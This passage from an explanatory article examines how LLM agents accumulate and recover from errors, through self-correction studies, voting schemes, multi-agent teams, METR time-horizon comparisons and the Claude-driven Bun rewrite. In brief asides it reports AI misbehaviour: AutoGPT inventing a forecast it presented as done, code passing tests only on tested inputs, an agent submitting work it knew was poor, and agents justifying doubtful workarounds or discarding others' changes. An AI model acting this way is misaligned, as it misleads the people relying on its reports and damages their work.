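A scaffold could catch more errors by presenting a model's own work to it as the user's, but this would help only if false alarms did not rise as well. The method also seems to work much better on planted errors than on real ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

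Reasoning models recover more easily from planted errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes partway through models' reasoning. Every model recovered from some of them, but all except the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that earlier mistakes in their context did not throw reasoning models off.

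### How often agents recover

An agent can check its work more easily than a model reviewing an exam answer can, because each action produces a result. If an agent types into the wrong box, the next screenshot shows the text in the wrong place.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents fix their own mistakes during ordinary work. They collected 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. Of the 1,403 errors found, the agents had fixed 725 without help.

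| Agent's model | Type of task | Errors | Share fixed without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

The newer Claude model made fewer errors than the older one and fixed more of those it made. The gap remained on the tasks where all three desktop agents had made errors. The lower figure for web tasks is harder to interpret because those runs used a different model and scaffold, and their recordings had no screenshots that could show a recovery.

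The agents typically noticed an error after about one step, and the median repair was complete after two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. A few repairs took far longer, up to 78 steps.

An agent that recovers from its errors can complete much longer tasks. If every unrepaired error were fatal and repairs took no extra work, fixing 65.9% of errors would cut the rate of fatal errors by about two-thirds. The agent could then finish tasks nearly three times as long at the same success rate.

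Agents completed the task in 20.6% of the runs where they made errors and fixed none of them, so some errors were harmless. Fixing every error didn't guarantee success either, since agents completed the task in only 60.0% of those runs. When they fixed only some of their errors, they completed it in 18.0% of runs, perhaps because one serious error can be enough to make a run fail. But runs with several errors were probably also on harder tasks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fixing errors.

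Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their repairs. After an agent had fixed one error, it fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of other errors. However, the agent may have already been able to fix errors of that type before the first repair. The later errors of the same type also show that fixing a mistake didn't always stop the agent from making that kind of mistake again.

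A model that notices an error may still fail to fix it. *CCTU* (2026) tests how well models use tools under complicated rules, and gives them detailed feedback when they break one. With that feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. If a checker flagged every error and nothing else, correcting 65% of them would reduce a 5% error rate to 1.7%, while correcting 19% would reduce it to 4.1%. Extra reasoning helped some models but made others worse, apparently because those models put more effort into defending a wrong approach.

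Repeated retries do not overcome this. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing programs over up to ten attempts. The first retry produced 53% of the total improvement. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model wrote the same wrong program all ten times.

Recovery depended most on whether the task was within the model's ability. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the task had already passed. Showing the model its full history of attempts didn't improve recovery, and on the hardest problems it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points.

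### What an external check adds

A model reviewing its own work uses much the same knowledge that led to the mistake. If it misread the question the first time, it may misread it again. A compiler or a test adds information the model didn't have, and its result doesn't depend on the model's earlier misreading. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such feedback as "less entangled with the original draft". In terms of the repair formula, a good external check catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms than self-review.

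It can also show where the error is, for example through an error message with a line number. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites research in which models often failed to find errors that they could correct once someone pointed them out.

However, outside feedback is not always reliable, and advice from a weaker model can make a stronger one less accurate. Reitich gave the small model Llama 3.2 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems by another model, Mistral. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, because it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones. With the roles reversed, the accuracy of Mistral, the weaker model, rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

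Extra material can make a model's revisions worse even when the task has a clear test. In another of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by a second model.

### What external checks miss

Most tests cover only part of what a program should do. If a test suite catches 80% of errors with no false alarms, and the model fixes every error caught, a 5% error rate per step falls only to 1%. Over 50 steps, the agent succeeds about 60% of the time. More rounds of checking with the same tests will not improve this.

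Tests can also be wrong, which matters more when a model writes them. *ExeCRE* (2026) examined methods in which a model generates tests and then corrects its code whenever one fails. Faulty tests flagged correct programs and triggered needless changes, and one method left the code worse than no correction would have. ExeCRE generates its tests from reference programs, and it reduces the problem by estimating each program's reliability and excluding tests from any that score below 0.95.

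If an agent edits a program after its tests pass, the test results are out of date because they apply only to the earlier version. *Looping Is Not Reliability* therefore proposes attaching each piece of evidence to the version of the program it describes.

The hardest errors to catch are those that satisfy the specification as written but not its intent. A program can pass its tests by returning the expected output for each tested input and nonsense for all others. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician meant. When AutoGPT saved its weather report in 2023, the scaffold confirmed that the file had been written, but the forecast was invented.

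Retrying until a test passes makes an agent more likely to end up with wrong work that passes the test. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing anyway. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the final result is a false pass 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a single attempt.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent can repair a mistake only if it can return to a state from which the task can still succeed. It can easily reverse an edit to a file if the scaffold has kept the old version, but it can't easily reverse an email to a customer, a payment, or the deletion of data without a backup.

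For reversible work, keeping old versions limits the harm from bad revisions. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes a scaffold that gives each version of an answer an error score. If a revision raises the score by more than 0.1, the scaffold restores the previous version. If the model switches back and forth between two answers, the scaffold keeps the one with the lower score. It stops after three rounds. These rules lower the corruption rate, but only to the extent that the error scores are accurate.

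A few irreversible steps can limit how much repair helps. In the first example, checking raised success over 50 steps from 8% to 43%. If five of those steps are irreversible, and the agent can check them only after taking them, success falls to 36%. Even if the agent repaired every error in the other 45 steps, success would reach only 77%.

A scaffold can also make an error irreversible by discarding the information needed to notice it. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models solve puzzles by making each move in a separate call that included only the current position. This kept the context short, but in later calls the models could not tell that an earlier move had been wrong.

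In one puzzle, which involves swapping two rows of pieces, the models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Taking a majority vote among several attempts did not help on those few moves, because most of the attempts made the same mistake. OpenAI's o4-mini never solved the version with 13 pieces in each row, which takes 195 moves.

Pushkin and Abbé then had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its first attempts disagreed. A bad move often led to a contradiction a few moves later, so the model could reconsider the move before committing to it. Success on the 195-move puzzle rose from zero to 76%.

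Real actions also need checking, but before the agent takes them instead of after. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared ways of using a record of what an agent had already done. When the scaffold only showed the model the record as text, its most common error was repeating an action it should have performed once. These errors disappeared when the scaffold used the record to refuse such repeats.

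The researchers then put mistakes into the record, and success fell along with the share of the record that was still correct. A check before an action can prevent damage that can't be repaired later, but a wrong record makes the check block the right action or allow the wrong one.

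## Splitting work into small steps, voting, and teams of agents

Besides checking for errors after a model makes them, a scaffold can use redundancy, having the model do each step several times and taking the most common answer. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures on how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts in this way. In his design, several lines carry each signal, and simple components take a majority vote among them. If three copies of a part each fail 1% of the time, and fail independently, at least two fail at once about 0.03% of the time. The voting components can also fail, so the method works only if every part's error rate is below a certain threshold.

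### Voting until one answer leads

Taking the same number of votes on every step wastes effort on the easy ones. A more efficient rule is to keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability:

accuracy after voting = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

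To see why, take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a mirror series that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio of the right answer's chance of winning to its chance of losing. With a step accuracy of 90%, a right vote is nine times as likely as a wrong one. Requiring a lead of three makes the odds 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, which is an accuracy of 99.86%.

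| Required lead, k | Average votes per step | Error rate per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 10% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.14% | 25% | practically 0% |
| 5 | 6.3 | 0.0017% | 98% | practically 0% |
| 7 | 8.8 | 0.00002% | 99.98% | 81% |

Raising the required lead by one adds a little over one vote per step and cuts the error rate about ninefold. A lead of six gives only a 15% chance of completing a million steps, so seven is the smallest lead with better than even odds. For a billion steps, a lead of ten is enough.

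In practice, wrong answers often differ from one another, which splits their votes. The right answer can then win even if the model gives it less than half the time, as long as no single wrong answer is more common.

Voting works far better on single steps than on long stretches of work. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step answer without error about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote among whole answers would almost never include two correct ones. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call to the model. With one step per call, the total cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

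### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson's group, mostly at the technology company Cognizant, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. The researchers used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

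Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a simple strategy. If the smallest disk had just moved, the model was to make the only legal move that left that disk in place. Otherwise, it was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. The model returned its move and the resulting positions, which the scaffold put into the next prompt. The prompt contained no other history, so the context did not grow as the task went on.

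Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on a random sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes but was expected to cost more for the whole puzzle. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice, which suggested that its errors were largely independent. The researchers calculated that a lead of three votes would give a 95% chance of a perfect solution. By the voting formula, a three-vote lead gives that chance only if the error rate is below about 0.37% per attempt.

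The scaffold also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked the model again. Responses past about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. At move 539,011, for example, the model treated a disk underneath the smallest one as free to move. It therefore found three legal moves where the instructions allowed for only one, and kept going over the same positions until it reached a 2,048-token limit.

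Long or badly formatted responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them mattered because they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the entire puzzle. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them.

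The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most votes ended after three responses, so later rounds added little to the cost. *Ingest*, an online reading note on the paper, puts the total at about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle almost instantly. They wanted to know whether a model could carry out a very long plan, not whether it could come up with one. The puzzle also suits voting. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit method for a ten-disk version, with shuffled labels so that they could not recall a memorised solution. Their accuracy fell with length as it would if small random errors were accumulating, and voting is good at removing such errors.

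### When every copy makes the same mistake

Voting fails when the copies share an error, because extra votes make the most common answer more likely to win even when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time on every step of a million-step task except one. On that step, something in the prompt makes it give the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Its average step accuracy is still 99.9%. A single attempt at the hard step succeeds 40% of the time, but voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers that to 23%, and requiring a lead of seven lowers it to 5.5%.

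Something like this nearly happened at move 10,241 of the Hanoi run, which took 18 votes, far more than any other move. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. One list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2, and in some responses the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg, which was illegal because disk 2 was on top. The right answer won partly because the wrong responses made the same move but wrote disk 13 in different places in the list, so the scaffold counted them as different answers.

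Shared errors were much more common in the puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé used, in which the model swaps two rows of checkers. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, they found that OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time. On the few checkers moves it failed on, it usually picked the right move but left one piece out of a long row of identical ones when copying out the new board. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle with one move per call, with voting added, and with LEAD, their method of planning several moves ahead when attempts disagree.

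| Pieces in each row | Moves needed | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Much of LEAD's advantage comes from also planning the hard move from an earlier position. For each disputed move, LEAD prompts the model for one plan that begins at the current position and another that begins one move earlier. In the version with 15 pieces in each row, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when its plan began at that move, and every time when its plan began two moves earlier. Without the plans from earlier positions, o4-mini's success on the 195-move puzzle fell from 76% to zero.

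Smaller steps are not always better, because splitting the work can remove what the model needs to get a hard step right. On the longer versions of the checkers puzzle, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves in each call than when it was limited to one.

One weakness of LEAD is that it looks ahead only when the first attempts disagree. With 17 pieces in each row, GPT-5.2's attempts often agreed on the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé had to compare 70 attempts per move to get enough disagreement. This raised the success rate to 80%, but used about 43 million tokens per solution, while ordinary voting used two million.

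Using several different models might be cheaper. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves differed a good deal between models, so a mixed group would be less likely to agree on a mistake, though they did not test this.

### Which tasks can be split and voted on

Most real work is harder to split than the Towers of Hanoi. Splitting a task into small steps requires knowing the steps in advance and fitting everything the next step needs into a short prompt. A programmer fixing a bug often doesn't know the second step until they have found the problem in the first, and the next step may depend on any part of a large program.

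The scaffold also has to recognise when two answers are the same. That is easy for a move in a puzzle, but two correct programs rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model's mistakes would affect the vote.

In a small experiment on multiplication, the model also did the splitting. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to divide each problem in two, voted on the proposals, and did the same with each part. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a single right answer that is easy to compare, so the experiment does not show that the method would work for writing software or planning a project.

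### Agents with different jobs

Many scaffolds divide work by role instead. For example, one copy of a model acts as project manager while others write or review code. These agents pass each other messages and files, which gives errors new ways to spread.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems, most of them using models from the GPT-4 era. The systems tested failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The paper sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

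Many of these failures could just as easily happen to an agent working alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists each type with its frequency. Repeating a finished step accounts for 15.7% of failures, and acting against the agent's own stated reasoning accounts for 13.2%. Problems that only a team can have are much rarer. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9%, and withholding information accounts for 0.8%. Missing, incomplete or mistaken checks make up 17.3%.

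When agents work in a line, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's starting point. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked how many agents adopted it. In chains, the statement spread from one agent to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team still gave a confident answer. Discussion doesn't always fix this. In another case, the agents' criticism of one another led them to drop a correct minority view.

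### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving both the same tools and total computing budget. In the first kind of team, a coordinator handed out the work. In the second, the agents discussed it among themselves, and the third combined both methods. In the fourth, called independent, the agents worked separately and the scaffold joined their results.

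| Task | Single agent's success | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best team raised success on financial analysis from 35% to 63%. Averaged across all benchmarks and team types, adding agents made almost no difference.

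Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks, which involve crafting an item from raw materials, don't divide naturally. In one of them, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item, although only the third job was necessary. The messages between them took up computing budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

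Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. With only six benchmarks, this effect is hard to separate from the effect of how easily a task divides.

The paper reports that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by unsolved tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification figures also did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. The results for independent teams are not evidence against voting, because the scaffold joined the agents' answers without comparing them.

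The Towers of Hanoi is as strictly sequential as the Minecraft tasks, yet splitting it into a million calls worked. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) partly explains why. It argues that passing a sequential task between agents only adds overhead unless the handover brings in new information or abilities, because the agent that did the last step already knows the result. In the Hanoi run, each handover kept everything the next call needed, which was the positions of the disks and the last move, and the extra votes added information about which answer was right. Meyerson and colleagues also used at least three responses per move, whereas Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed.

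### When no agent checks the whole

A team can also fail because each agent looks after its own part and none of them tests the finished product. Psychologists call a similar pattern in groups of people diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this problem in AI agents by having Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

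The instructions called for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to put first.

Programs written by teams running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those written by a single agent. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at three points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model's ability, or its behaviour when working alone, was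 therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Teams running Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. The difference shrank to four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task, and consistently explained part of it only with Opus 4.7.

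Missing more cases also made the teams' programs cheaper, so the gap does not show that the teams were worse programmers. But an ordinary bug that appeared only when the parts ran together could go unnoticed in the same way. Reviewing each part did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

Putting one agent in charge of safety worked better. The project manager named one of the programmers as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. Together, these changes brought the teams' sepsis programs back to about the level of a single agent's. They also worked best on the news task, although teams running Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind.

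## How much of the improvement came from training and how much from scaffolds

METR's estimate of the best 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a roughly 90-fold increase. Both the models and the scaffolds improved in those years, so either could explain the growth.

Perhaps the agent loops of 2023 were sound and the models were too weak to use them. AutoGPT already gave its model tools, the results of its actions and a way to stop. When GPT-4 wrote that it needed to read a web page and then ran another search, the error came from the model rather than the scaffold.

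Perhaps the models could already do longer tasks but their scaffolds held them back. BabyAGI, for example, looked up the names of earlier tasks but left out their results. On WebArena, GPT-4 completed more than twice as many tasks with a later scaffold as with the first one.

The answer affects how much a model can improve after its release. Any competent programmer can write a new scaffold for an old model, but training a better model takes far more money and computing power.

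### What a model does not learn by imitation

A language model first learns by imitation. It predicts the next token of a passage that someone wrote, and the training program adjusts it according to how well it did. The next prediction starts from the original passage, whatever the model predicted before, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. An agent has to do so all the time, because much of its context consists of its earlier actions and their results.

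In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much harm compounding errors can do to a program that learns by copying an expert. For example, a program that learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver has hardly any examples of a car with two wheels on the grass. Once it drifts off the road, it has little to copy, so its next action is likely to be wrong too.

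In the worst case, the first mistake makes every later step wrong. Suppose a task has n steps and the program's error rate in familiar situations is e per step. A first mistake at step t also makes the remaining n − t steps wrong. Adding this up over every possible t gives an average of roughly e × n² / 2 wrong steps, as long as e × n is small. If the program recovered from each mistake immediately, the average would be only e × n. The table gives the average number of wrong steps when e is 1%.

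| After a mistake, the program | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers at once | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gets up to two more steps wrong | up to 0.6 | up to 1.2 | up to 2.4 |
| Never recovers | 2.0 | 7.2 | 25 |

Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the program act during training, over several rounds, so that it also learns what to do in situations its own mistakes created. The number of wrong steps can then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

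The quadratic growth is an upper limit, and the middle row shows that a little recovery is enough to avoid it. All three programs have the same chance of a perfect run, 0.99ⁿ, so the formula pⁿ, which counts any mistake as a failure, gives the same result for each. Imitation can lower the chance of repairing a mistake, which determines how well an agent does on long tasks when mistakes aren't fatal.

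Language models have an advantage over the program in the driving example because they train on people's writing, which includes corrections, arguments and bug reports. Tsui's experiments with planted errors suggest that models learn something from these but often don't use it.

### Practice on whole tasks

Reinforcement learning gives a model practice with its own mistakes. The training program runs the agent on a task many times, checks each result (for example, by testing the code it wrote), and makes the actions in successful runs more likely. A successful run in which the agent noticed and fixed a mistake can earn the same reward as a faultless one, so the model also learns to recover from mistakes. Will Brown, a researcher at Morgan Stanley, presented the method in a talk as a way to improve agents beyond rewording their prompts (Brown (2025), in *What RL Means for Agents*).

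A reward given only at the end of a run doesn't show which steps led to success, and an agent that never succeeds gets no reward. If every step must be right, an agent with 95% step accuracy completes a 200-step task about once in 28,000 attempts, too rarely to learn much from it. At 98%, it succeeds about once in 57 attempts. Practice on shorter tasks can therefore raise step accuracy enough for the agent to learn from longer ones, and progress on long tasks may then speed up.

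Some of the clearest evidence for the effect of training comes from related models that differ mainly in whether they were trained to reason with reinforcement learning. In Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 could add many times more numbers in one response than DeepSeek-V3, and earlier mistakes in the context did not make the reasoning models less accurate. But R1 also writes out far more working before it answers, which accounts for some of its advantage.

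Reinforcement learning may not be the only way to provide this practice. Training on examples of corrections helped in a study by Tsui but not in one by Kumar and colleagues, perhaps because Tsui tested models on planted errors and Kumar's group tested them on real ones.

### What scaffolds do now

The core of a modern scaffold resembles AutoGPT's. In *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Kasper (2026) says it assembles the context, offers tools, runs the loop and interprets the model's tool calls. Most of the changes since 2023 have been to the parts around the loop.

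Coding agents now usually work in a project folder under version control, which saves a snapshot of the files, called a commit, on request. If the agent commits after each small change, it can easily undo a bad edit by restoring the earlier version. It can also write plans and findings to files in the folder and reread them later, so it depends less on a look-up that may return the wrong note. It is often instructed to run the project's tests before starting the next item.

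When the context is nearly full, many scaffolds have the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary. Others start a fresh session that reads the notes. Both methods remove old mistakes from the context, but they can also remove information the agent still needs.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares four scaffolds. In ReAct, the simplest, the model takes an action, receives the result and takes the next action. OpenAI's Codex is a similar loop with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start other agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both companies' scaffolds have long, detailed prompts, which include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In Triframe, which METR built, one call to the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions,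 and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated one.

### Old models in new scaffolds, new models in simple ones

METR measured most of its published time horizons with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, which it has not tuned for any one company's models. Critics suspected that this made the horizons too short, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. METR therefore ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its usual scaffolds.

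Neither company's scaffold was clearly better than METR's. When METR recalculated the horizons from random samples of its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better for GPT-5, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The run logs suggest why the extra features did not help more. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code and discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. Another task limited the number of times the agent could query a function, and in several runs the agent used up most of its queries in a script that didn't print the answers. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work "if you want", although there was no user to reply.

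METR also checked whether the agents had run out of tokens, but raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the horizon. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for the Codex scaffold, though it doubted that using it would more than double the horizon. METR's versions of both scaffolds were imperfect, and the companies designed the originals for people who check in on the work. The test was also noisy enough that it could miss a moderate difference, but its results make it unlikely that a better scaffold would have multiplied either model's horizon several times over.

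The table puts this comparison next to others from earlier studies in which either the model or the scaffold stayed roughly the same.

| Stayed the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, on WebArena | First scaffold to a later one | 14% to 35.5% success |
| o4-mini, on a 195-move checkers puzzle | One move per call to LEAD | 0% to 76% success |
| Opus 4.5, on METR's tasks | ReAct to Claude Code | No clear difference |
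| GPT-5, on METR's tasks | Triframe to Codex | No clear difference |
| METR's general-purpose scaffolds | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Horizon of 3.5 minutes to 5 hours 20 |

The first two rows show that scaffolds can matter a great deal. If WebArena's tasks followed METR's logistic curve with a slope between 0.6 and 1, raising the success rate from 14.41% to 35.5% would be equivalent to making the horizon three to seven times as long. That is a large gain, but far smaller than the 90-fold growth in horizons. The calculation is only a rough guide, because WebArena's tasks are short and the later scaffold's designers could study the benchmark, which was already public.

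LEAD's gain is even larger, but it depends on a puzzle that divides into moves with a single correct answer.

The last row is the best evidence for the first explanation. METR measured 5 hours and 20 minutes by running Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a scaffold no more elaborate than AutoGPT. Evidently, a strong model in a simple loop can do work that takes people hours. The row doesn't show which part of the model's development was responsible, since newer models differ from older ones in size, data and context window as well as in reinforcement learning.

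Better models may also have made some scaffolding unnecessary. AutoGPT required a plan and self-criticism in every reply, and reasoning models now produce both without a special format. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which suggests that the best scaffold depends on the model. Companies adapt their scaffolds to their own models, so training and scaffolds may not each account for a fixed share of the improvement.

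### How Claude rewrote Bun in 11 days

METR's comparison left out people, but on large projects an engineer can redesign the scaffold while the agents work. Jarred Sumner did this in May 2026, when Anthropic's Claude translated Bun into the programming language Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in unusual detail. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so the account also advertises his employer's product.

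Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Memory management mistakes had kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects code with many of these mistakes before it can run. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it into Rust.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. A group of agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the results in a second file. Every later agent could read both. Sumner tried the process on three Zig files before starting on all 1,448.

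The scaffold was Claude Code, running about 50 workflows over the 11 days. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, received the change without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found a memory bug in code that had compiled without errors. The code passed a piece of memory to another library to close later, then freed the memory itself, so the library would have used the memory after it was freed and then freed it again.

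Up to 64 agents worked at once. The first attempt went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing a folder ran version-control commands that hid or discarded one another's changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project. Later, agents began writing long comments to justify doubtful workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. In both cases, Sumner changed the process for all the agents instead of correcting the code by hand.

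None of the translated code worked at first. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes Sumner's figure of about 16,000 compiler errors, or 11 for every original file. The agents fixed them one section of the program at a time, mostly overnight, then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none had been skipped. The tokens cost about $165,000 at list prices.

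According to the formula pⁿ, this project should almost certainly have failed. If each file had to be right the first time, even 99% accuracy per file would give a one in two million chance of getting all 1,448 right. The agents were much less accurate than that, but the compiler and the tests reported thousands of mistakes while they were still easy to fix.

The work was also easy to divide. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, or roughly four hours per file, which was within the time horizon of the best models that spring. Getting the files to work together was harder to divide, but the tests could show which part had failed.

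### What the tests missed

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. On one platform they made almost 1.4 million checks. Even so, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke because of it. The team has fixed them all.

Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a call inside an assertion always runs. The Rust translation used an assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, and one such assertion contained the call that registered a file for live updates. The feature therefore worked in developers' builds but broke for users.

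In another regression, an agent set a size to a temporary value of 64 and left a comment that a later phase would replace it, but none did. As a result, the number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

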